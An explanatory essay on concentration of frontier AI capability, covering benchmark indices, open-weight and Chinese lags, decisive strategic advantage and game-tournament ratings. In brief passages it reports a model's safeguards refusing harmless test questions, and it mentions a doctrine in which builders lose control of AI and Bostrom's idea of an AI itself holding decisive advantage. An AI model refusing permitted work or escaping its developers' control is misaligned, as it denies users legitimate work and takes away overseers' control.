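# Concentration of decisive capability in a few frontier AI systems, and what follows from it for strategy

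## What it means for decisive capability to be concentrated

A frontier AI system is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached at a given date. Frontier systems write software, work through problems in mathematics and science, and operate other programs. Older systems were often narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, played the board game Go better than any human but did nothing else. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build frontier systems. Governments and rival companies therefore have to judge what the holders of the best systems can win with them, from commercial contests to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, conflicts between states.

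Decisive capability determines who wins a given contest, rather than merely helping a contestant. It is more concentrated when fewer systems, developers or states hold it or win the contests it decides.

### Frontier systems and what goes into them

In November 2026 the three big American developers all released new flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the vendors' own announcements, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Neon from Google, along with Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs new models through a standard set of tests and combines the results into an index, placed Fable 5.2 first, though only at its maximum setting, and Astra second. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one setting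 lower, the top models tie at 62 points.

The frontier moves, so a system can drop out of it without changing. Someone also has to decide how close to the top a system must be to count as frontier. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will decide which new models count for the US government's purposes. It will use a secret benchmark that a June 2026 order directs three federal bodies to develop.

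Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs become useful. Training a model and running it both take computing power, or compute, which analysts often count in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI, a university institute, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of that total, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The inputs to frontier systems are thus concentrated too, though in different companies from the systems themselves.

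An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, customers send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and whoever controls the servers can refuse the requests. All the November flagships on TecAdmin's list are closed. Open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Such a gap, measured in score points or in months, is called the leader's lead or the follower's lag. A follower can shorten its lag by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

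A model does rather little on its own. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so the tester's choice of harness affects the score. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in 2026, it moved a test of command-line work from a harness named Terminus 2 to a minimal one named mini-SWE-agent, according to a notice reposted by the newsletter The Code. For coding agents, it scores pairs of model and harness. Because a score reflects both, an analyst who compares two models tested in different harnesses may be comparing the harnesses.

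### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writing on AI strategy often fails to distinguish three claims: that few systems are at the top, that those systems win the contests they enter, and that winning those contests settles conflicts.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between having the best systems, winning a contest with them, and settling the wider conflict. Suppose the developers of state A hold the world's two best systems for finding and exploiting software flaws, far ahead of everyone else's, and A uses them to attack state B's electricity grid. If the attack fails because B's engineers keep the grid's controls off every outside network, A still has the best systems but hasn't won the contest. Now suppose instead that the attack works and B's cities lose power for a week. B restores the power, still has its army and nuclear missiles, and refuses what A demanded. A's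 systems have then won the contest without changing the state of the conflict.

Test scores are evidence of who is at the top, but finding out who wins requires results from contests. An Elo rating is a score calculated from the results of matches, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. For hacking, results can come from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people test attack and defence. Neither test scores nor contest results are strong evidence that a defeated state would give in, because that depends on what the state has left and what it is prepared to suffer. In an interview that he and his co-author Nikita Lalwani gave to 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that nuclear deterrence, as long as it holds, limits what even a technologically very powerful state can impose on a less advanced one.

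Some people hold all three claims and have an argument that connects them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to do most of the work of AI research. Each advance would then speed up the next, so that a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would use its systems for military research, obtain weapons and defences that no rival could match, and neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The paper also describes a replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks but deny that it will yield military technology with which one actor prevails over all others. They can accept that a few systems lead and even that those systems win a great deal. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely share the dominance camp's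 expectations about how powerful AI will become, but think that its builders would lose control of it, in which case leading the race would not make anyone the victor.

If the dominance doctrine is right, the three claims can be all true or all false together. But that conclusion needs an argument, because a table of benchmark scores does not establish it.

### Concentration by model, by developer and by state

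How concentrated the frontier looks depends heavily on what one counts. TecAdmin's November list has eight models on it. Google made three of them, Anthropic and OpenAI two each, and Alibaba one. Seven of the eight are American. The largest holder's share is therefore one eighth if the unit is the model, three eighths if it is the developer and seven eighths if it is the state. (The list records releases and does not rank them, and some entries are cheaper siblings of a flagship. The fractions show what the choice of unit does and are no measure of today's concentration.)

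The right unit for measuring concentration depends on who is measuring it. A bank worried about a hidden flaw in the software it relies on should count models, treating Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one because they share the same underlying model. A company deciding whether to hold back a new system counts the other developers, who may release something similar next month, and a defence ministry mostly counts states.

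How concentrated frontier AI is by country depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 American developers have built every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Large-scale models as a whole are spread more widely. Of those that Epoch AI knows of, over half come from the United States and a quarter from China, while the European Union has 45 and the United Kingdom 42. Training compute is concentrated in two countries. On a dashboard that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch's data, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total for frontier models.

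Counting by state also assumes that a country's government can use what its companies have made, which is only partly true of the United States now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) give three reasons to think the gap between company and government matters less than it seems. First, the government can buy the capability, and has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, it may tie itself more closely to the companies later. Third, rivals may assume a close link whether or not there is one. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although a private firm had built it to play a game. The third reason seems the strongest, because it holds even if the government never signs another contract. However,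 it concerns what rivals will fear and leaves open what the American government could do.

### Building a system, having access to it, putting it to use

Rankings list a system under its builder, but the group of people who can use it may be much larger or much smaller. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index with 60 points and noted that the model was unavailable at the time. The best model customers could use, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56, so the top score overstated what was available by four points.

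Access can also differ between customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than Fable 5.2, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and some enterprise customers who use it through a security product. Giving a system, or its less restricted version, only to vetted users is called trusted access. At the other extreme, publishing a model's weights gives access to anyone with the compute to run it, including people in countries that have never built one.

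An organisation with access to a system still has to connect it to its data, change its procedures and train its staff before it can put the system to use. An army may have a contract for the best model in the world and not have acted on it. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper on the case for racing to build superhuman AI, makes a similar point about whole economies. It allows that a state might gain its advantage by spreading advanced AI through its economy, without having led in development. If AI diffuses gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that leads in development need not gain a decisive military advantage. This applies less if a builder pulls ahead within months, because others then have little time to benefit from diffusion.

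### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme form of decisive capability is called "decisive strategic advantage." The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. He was thinking of the leading AI project, or the AI itself, as the holder. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage required depends on the holder's circumstances, so technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

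Patell and Guest use a newer definition of decisive strategic advantage, from forthcoming work by Coates. A state has this advantage if it can "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and can stay in that position indefinitely. This definition no longer mentions world domination, but it is almost as demanding. A state that could win any naval battle but still had to bargain over trade would not qualify, nor would one whose rivals were going to catch up in two years. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore one large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and to keep doing so.

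A state could have a good deal of power without having a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. Subnuclear dominance would decide many contests and perhaps some wars, but the advantage would not be decisive, because a rival with nuclear weapons could still refuse to give up what it cared about most.

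Researchers disagree about whether any AI system could give a state decisive capability. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility seriously, while Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear" and report that Coates finds it unlikely. Having that capability also would not determine what a state did with it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years in the 1940s and did not try to conquer the world with it. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, attributes this restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints.

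A recent change in US government terminology makes this literature easier to misread. In technical writing, "superintelligence" means AI that surpasses human intellect in every domain, which researchers treat as a future technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new term means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in the existing statute, which covers much simpler software than a frontier model. The order also calls for a draft of a new legal definition within 60 days, but until Congress adopts one, "super intelligence" in official statements keeps that broad meaning. For example, the government's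 AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". The next sentence on the site is about setting global standards and gaining economic and security benefits, but a reader of Bostrom would take the quoted phrase for a bid for world domination.

### The order of the judgement

An analyst who wants to know what a lead in AI implies should first measure it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The analyst can then test whether the leading systems win the contests they enter, and ask whether winning would be decisive. Finally, the analyst should estimate how long the lead will last, because a capability that would settle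 a conflict this year is much less useful if the rival will have it by next summer.

The last step is to decide whether a state should race, how a developer should release a system that is ahead of the rest, and whether governments should restrict access to it. Answering "no" to an earlier question changes these decisions but doesn't remove the need to make them. Even if a decisive strategic advantage is impossible, a rival government may still believe that one is coming, and Patell and Guest worry that this belief could tempt it into a preventive attack, launched now because it expects to be weaker later. A system that could never settle a war may still be able to shut down a hospital's network, which is reason enough for its developer to think about who gets it first.

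## Measuring how far the leading systems are ahead

Analysts usually state a lead in AI in months, because months can be compared across tests in a way that score points can't, and a ministry or a company can plan around them. To calculate the lead, an analyst picks a measure, finds the date when a frontier system first matched the trailing system's score, and counts the months from that date to the trailing system's release.

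The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this procedure to the Artificial Analysis index as it stood on 17 June 2026. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the lag. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That nine-point gap doesn't affect the lag, because the method measures only how much earlier a closed model reached the open model's score. It is safer to report both the lag and the gap in points.

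The lag also depends on when it is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. Measuring from the leader's release to the follower's matching release therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging the lag over every day, other things being equal.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index makes one score out of many

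A single test is useful for only a short time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so a test can only compare models that score in between. Models improve quickly and soon leave that range. Epoch's index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41.

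The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability (its score on the index), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

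Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. This works because many models were run on some of the same tests. A model gets a score only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the results so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects the maximum for tests with known faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows that some of the results come from the models' developers.

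Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both numbers are conventions, and so is the zero point, so the gap between two models is meaningful in points but not as a percentage. A model at 150 is 8 points, or 5%, below one at 158. If Epoch had set its anchors at 30 and 50, the same two models would score 50 and 58, and the 8-point gap would be 14%.

Points on the index are easy to convert into months because the frontier has risen at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, and earlier estimates gave about 15. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, a lag of four months corresponds to 5 points. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra stood at 167 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, stood at 165. At the same rate, that two-point gap corresponds to 1.6 months.

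A lead of 1.6 months may be no lead at all, given how uncertain the scores are. In a table that Epoch published in May, GPT-5.5 has 158.2 points with a range from 155.4 to 165.8, and that range takes in the central scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. (Errors that two models share cancel out when one compares them, so the ranges exaggerate the doubt somewhat.)

Converting points to months also assumes a constant rate of progress. ProPakistani, a news site, reported a record of 161 for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data, has since put the frontier at 174. If the scale did not change in between, the frontier gained 13 points in about half a year. At that pace, 8 points would equal less than four months of progress, compared with more than six at the older rate. When progress is this uneven, looking up the date the frontier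 passed a score is better than dividing points by a trend rate.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, and by 8 index points. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

The four-month lag is shorter than the 8-point gap suggests, since at 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points should take between six and seven months. The difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To decide this, it randomly resamples its benchmark data many times and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors the open models, and if Epoch instead required their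 central score to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag that the data allow, and six is the better estimate of how far behind the open models probably were.

The estimated lag can depend on whether a score within another model's range counts as a tie. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch's table gives it 151.6 points, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so by the central scores the frontier had passed Kimi's level at least five months earlier. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, scored 156.6, which is also within Kimi's range. Treating that as a tie would reduce Kimi's lag to two months.

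For hacking skills there are separate measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran open and closed models through 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a web application. The tasks range from 18 that a technically minded non-expert could do to 8 that call for more than ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months earlier, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. (On simulated networks GLM-5.2's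 lag was nearer seven months.)

AISI warns against projecting its result forward to conclude that open models are catching up. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the frontier of February, so it had yet to match those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two assessments can both be right, since AISI's identifies when the leading models were at GLM-5.2's level and CAISI's compares GLM-5.2 with the strongest models at its release.

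The lags reported in autumn 2026 are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photos of IKEA furniture (23 September) and the six to seven months on its cyber index mentioned earlier (16 October). Each figure covers a single field and comes from a different test than AISI's, so they don't prove that the gap has widened, but they make it hard to argue that it was still narrowing.

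### China against the United States

The gap between US and Chinese models is largely the same measurement as the gap between closed and open models, because the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. If analysts use the same rule and the same months, the Chinese lag cannot be longer than the lag of any Chinese open model. Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models doesn't contradict the four-to-six-month lag for open models in early 2026, because the average covers the period from 2023 on, during which the gap varied between 4 and 14 months.

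More recent estimates cluster around half a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 if its developers could not follow the Americans' work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying "six to nine months". These estimates are probably not independent, because several writers in this field use Epoch's scores.

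| What was behind, and on which measure | Period or date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Epoch index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, Epoch index | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, AISI's internal cyber tests | Models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, 70 narrow cyber tasks | Model of June 2026 | 4 | AISI |
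| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 narrow cyber tasks | Tested in mid-2026 | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.3, Epoch cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, Epoch index | From 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, general estimate | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 | ChinaTalk |

News reports from the same year reached different conclusions. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which China's shortfall fell to 6% in June, from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the preceding year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the shortfall at around 3% by October. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that China had taken the lead on several key indicators.

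A percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Under Epoch's formula, with the slope and difficulty of ARC-AGI, two hypothetical models at 150 and 158 points have expected scores of 72% and 93%, a gap of 21 percentage points. If both developers gain 14 points over the next year, the expected scores rise to 98.0% and 99.6%. The gap is then less than two percentage points, although the follower is as many months behind as before. Part of the fall that the press reported may be real. But estimating how long China needs to catch up requires knowing when American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now, and neither percentage shows that.

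The best evidence that the gap really narrowed is Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Artificial Analysis scores from later that month of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57 for Kimi K3, which put Kimi K3 four points behind the leader and one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

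Artificial Analysis had changed its tests between the two measurements, so the gap's growth from 4 points to 18 doesn't measure how much ground China lost. Tom's Hardware also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models lag by three to six months, and forecasts that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as access to chips and to American models' outputs tightens. Nobody had measured a nine-month gap when that forecast appeared.

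Sources also disagree about whether the United States has held first place throughout. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy with an AI news blog, says that American and Chinese models have been trading the top position, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. No Chinese model has ever ranked first on Epoch's index. Rankings built from different tests can disagree like this when the top models are close. Epoch's index is the stronger evidence here because its method and scores are public, while the other claim is second-hand.

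Zilan Qian of the research centre GovAI observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China months behind, while commentators have kept describing it as catching up. She attributes the mismatch partly to people counting things such as resources and ambitions as frontier capability. A lag of about six months in late 2026, give or take a couple of months, fits the measurements better than a nearly closed gap.

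### A stable group with an unstable first place

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

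Not all of these changes moved the lead from one developer to another. Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between developers since March 2023. If both counts use comparable scores, a developer overtook its own earlier model in at least five of the 17 cases.

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the leading group can stay the same while its leader keeps changing. Suppose three developers each release a flagship every six months, two months apart, and each flagship lands on a trend line that rises by 15 points a year. Every release then beats the previous best by 2.5 points, and first place changes hands every two months. Suppose a fourth developer's new models only match where the trend line stood seven months earlier. Each is 8.75 points below the line at release, whereas the other three developers' flagships fall at most 7.5 points below it before they are replaced. The fourth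 developer therefore stays in fourth place, however often it releases.

The group is stable in this example because the outsider's lag is longer than the interval between a leader's releases. If the lag fell to three months, the fourth developer would regularly overtake whichever of the three had gone longest without a release. Something like this happened in July, when Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8.

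Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, when the lead changed again, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An analyst planning a year ahead should expect several more changes, so it is more useful to ask who can stay in the leading group than who is first today.

### Errors in measuring a lead

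Saturation is the easiest error to spot, because several models score at or near the maximum. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven American and Chinese models build a website for a fictitious coffee shop, and according to El Financiero most of them got full marks for function. The prices differed a great deal ($48.99 with Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3), so the exercise helps compare costs, but the task was too easy to show which model is more capable.

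Replacing saturated tests can change the measured lead. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week, dropping the saturated science test GPQA Diamond and adding harder tests. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the revisions and by 57 to 55 after the first, and the two tied at 53 after the second, though neither model had changed. A lead that depends on the edition of an index is too small to build a strategy on, and scores from different editions are not comparable.

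Public release dates can hide part of a lead. Epoch leaves out models that have too few public results, and warns that closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes, for example, that nobody outside Anthropic could independently test Claude Mythos 5 because it was not released to the public. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its model at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. The follower may also be holding something back. When a developer announces results from a system that outsiders cannot yet use, that is a sign that the public frontier is out of date.

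Some developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability. These models do well on public tests and worse on tests whose questions are secret, a pattern Epoch reports for open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Artificial Analysis has responded by raising the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45%. Developers' own tables deserve similar caution, because developers choose which tests to include. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests published by Moonshot, on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

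Private tests can also err in the other direction, by overstating the gap. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and according to the same LessWrong comparison, a badly run host can lower a model's score.

Differences in set-up are harder to detect because testers often do not report them. Epoch AI once ran a model 16 times on a test, got an average of 0.55, and could not reproduce the scores that others had published. It suspected differences in settings, but other testers had often not disclosed their prompts. Claude Fable 5 introduced a more unusual difference in set-up. Its safeguards refused some harmless test questions, so testers had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and passing the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8,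 so the score partly reflects the older model's performance.

The four-month lag that AISI measured may be longer than the practical lag for an attacker on a fixed budget, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens and tokens from open models are much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model, cost $6.12. For the same money, GLM-5.2 could have made about two and a half times as many attempts.

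An average can hide a large gap in one field. When Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index, it led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, a gap of less than a month's progress. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it scored 88% and the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, shows a wider spread. It scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a test of automating office work, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%.

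It is a mistake to treat a gap in one field as a general one. Tom's Hardware describes Epoch's figure of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier as a gap in intelligence, but the figure appears to come from Epoch's cyber index. A bank worried about hackers should use that figure, while a ministry comparing the two countries' scientific research should look for a measurement in that field.

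## Measuring whether a few systems win most contests

A benchmark score measures how many of a fixed set of tasks a system can do, but the result of a contest also depends on the opponent. Suppose two systems score 80% and 82% on a test. We can't tell from those scores whether they would split their matches almost evenly or the higher-scoring one would win nearly all of them.

In chess, small advantages can grow into a decisive one. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess against each other and used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate each side's chances throughout each game. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle game. Late in most of its games, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, was close to certain of winning.

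A tournament can also rank systems differently from a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, but *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 leaderboard, based on ten games, with Carbon first and Fable 5.2 third.

### From match results to ratings

If system A's Elo rating is d points above system B's, A's expected score against B is

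P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, so P is the probability of winning only in games without draws. P is 50% when the ratings are equal and 91% with a lead of 400 points. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged.

Because a released model's weights stay fixed, analysts can fit all the results at once instead of updating ratings after each game, as is usual for human players. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each system has a strength γ and A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and find the strengths that best fit the results. Taking 400 × log₁₀ γ puts the strengths on the Elo scale.

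Plomecka and colleagues fitted ratings of this kind to 147,015 matches among 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ten games include chess, poker, bargaining over a pool of items and a word game played in teams. Every game has the same total weight in the fit, so poker, with almost 30,000 matches, counts no more than chess, with fewer than 9,000. Carbon's rating is 424, Gemini 4 Argon's is 361 and GPT-5.2's is 177. With the usual slope of 400, Carbon's expected score is 59% against Argon, 81% against GPT-5.2 and 88% against GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-rated model.

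These percentages average over very different games. Plomecka and colleagues also rate the models separately in each one, and Carbon's expected score against GPT-5.2 changes a great deal:

| Game | Carbon's rating minus GPT-5.2's | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All games combined | 247 | 81% |
| Chess | 817 | 99% |
| Word association | 544 | 96% |
| Bargaining | 191 | 75% |
| Dots and Boxes | −391 | 10% |

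In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing lines on a grid and capture the squares they complete. Carbon ranked last of 39 models in this game, although it ranked first or second in each of the other eight games it played. It used more than twice as many tokens per turn as any other model in Dots and Boxes, so low token use doesn't explain its poor result.

The combined scale makes a typical match look closer than it is. On average, two models differ by 92 points on the combined scale, which gives the stronger model an expected score of 63%. Within a single game, they differ by an average of 235 points, which gives the stronger model an expected score of 79%. The combined gap is smaller because the model that is ahead in one game is often behind in another.

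In text-only chess, the earlier tournament by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1325 and Grok 4 at 773. The 552-point difference implies an expected score of 96% for Gemini against Grok. Gemini's 1325 and Carbon's 424 do not show that the older model is stronger, because the two lists cover different games and entrants and have different zero points.

### Games with many players

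Elo ratings describe contests between two sides. For a game with more players and a single winner, the Plackett–Luce rule gives each player i a skill λ_i and sets

probability that i wins = λ_i / (sum of the skills of everyone in the game)

With two players, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) applied the rule to 999 games among 49 models. The game imitates the television show *Survivor*, with seven models playing under anonymous names. In each of the first five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a pitch to the whole group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two, so a player has to survive the votes without antagonizing the players it outlasts.

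GPT-5.5 was well ahead, with an estimated skill of 5.64, compared with 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-Codex. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas an average player would win one in seven. Against the six models ranked directly below it, whose skills add up to 14.25, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64 / (5.64 + 14.25), or 28%, of games. A system can therefore be the favourite against each rival individually and still lose most contests against several strong rivals at once.

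Converting skills into Elo points makes ratings from the two tournaments comparable. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 104 points in Agent Island and 107 on the ten-game leaderboard. The similarity of these leads is probably luck, because GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 140 points in one and 76 in the other. Still, GPT-5.5 is ahead of both models in two very different sets of games, which is better evidence of general strength than either result alone.

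### Putting a number on concentration

Ratings predict individual contests, but to find out whether a few systems win most of them, an analyst needs each system's share of the wins. The simplest summary is the combined share of the top k systems. For example, if five systems have shares of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3%, the top two hold 75%.

The top-k share ignores how wins are divided inside the group, and it depends on the choice of k. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, avoids both problems. It is the sum of the squared shares:

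H = 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.07² + 0.03² = 0.34

H is 1 if one system wins everything and 1/n if n systems win equally often, so 1/H can be read as an effective number of contenders. Here it is 2.9, so wins are about as concentrated among these five systems as they would be among three that won equally often.

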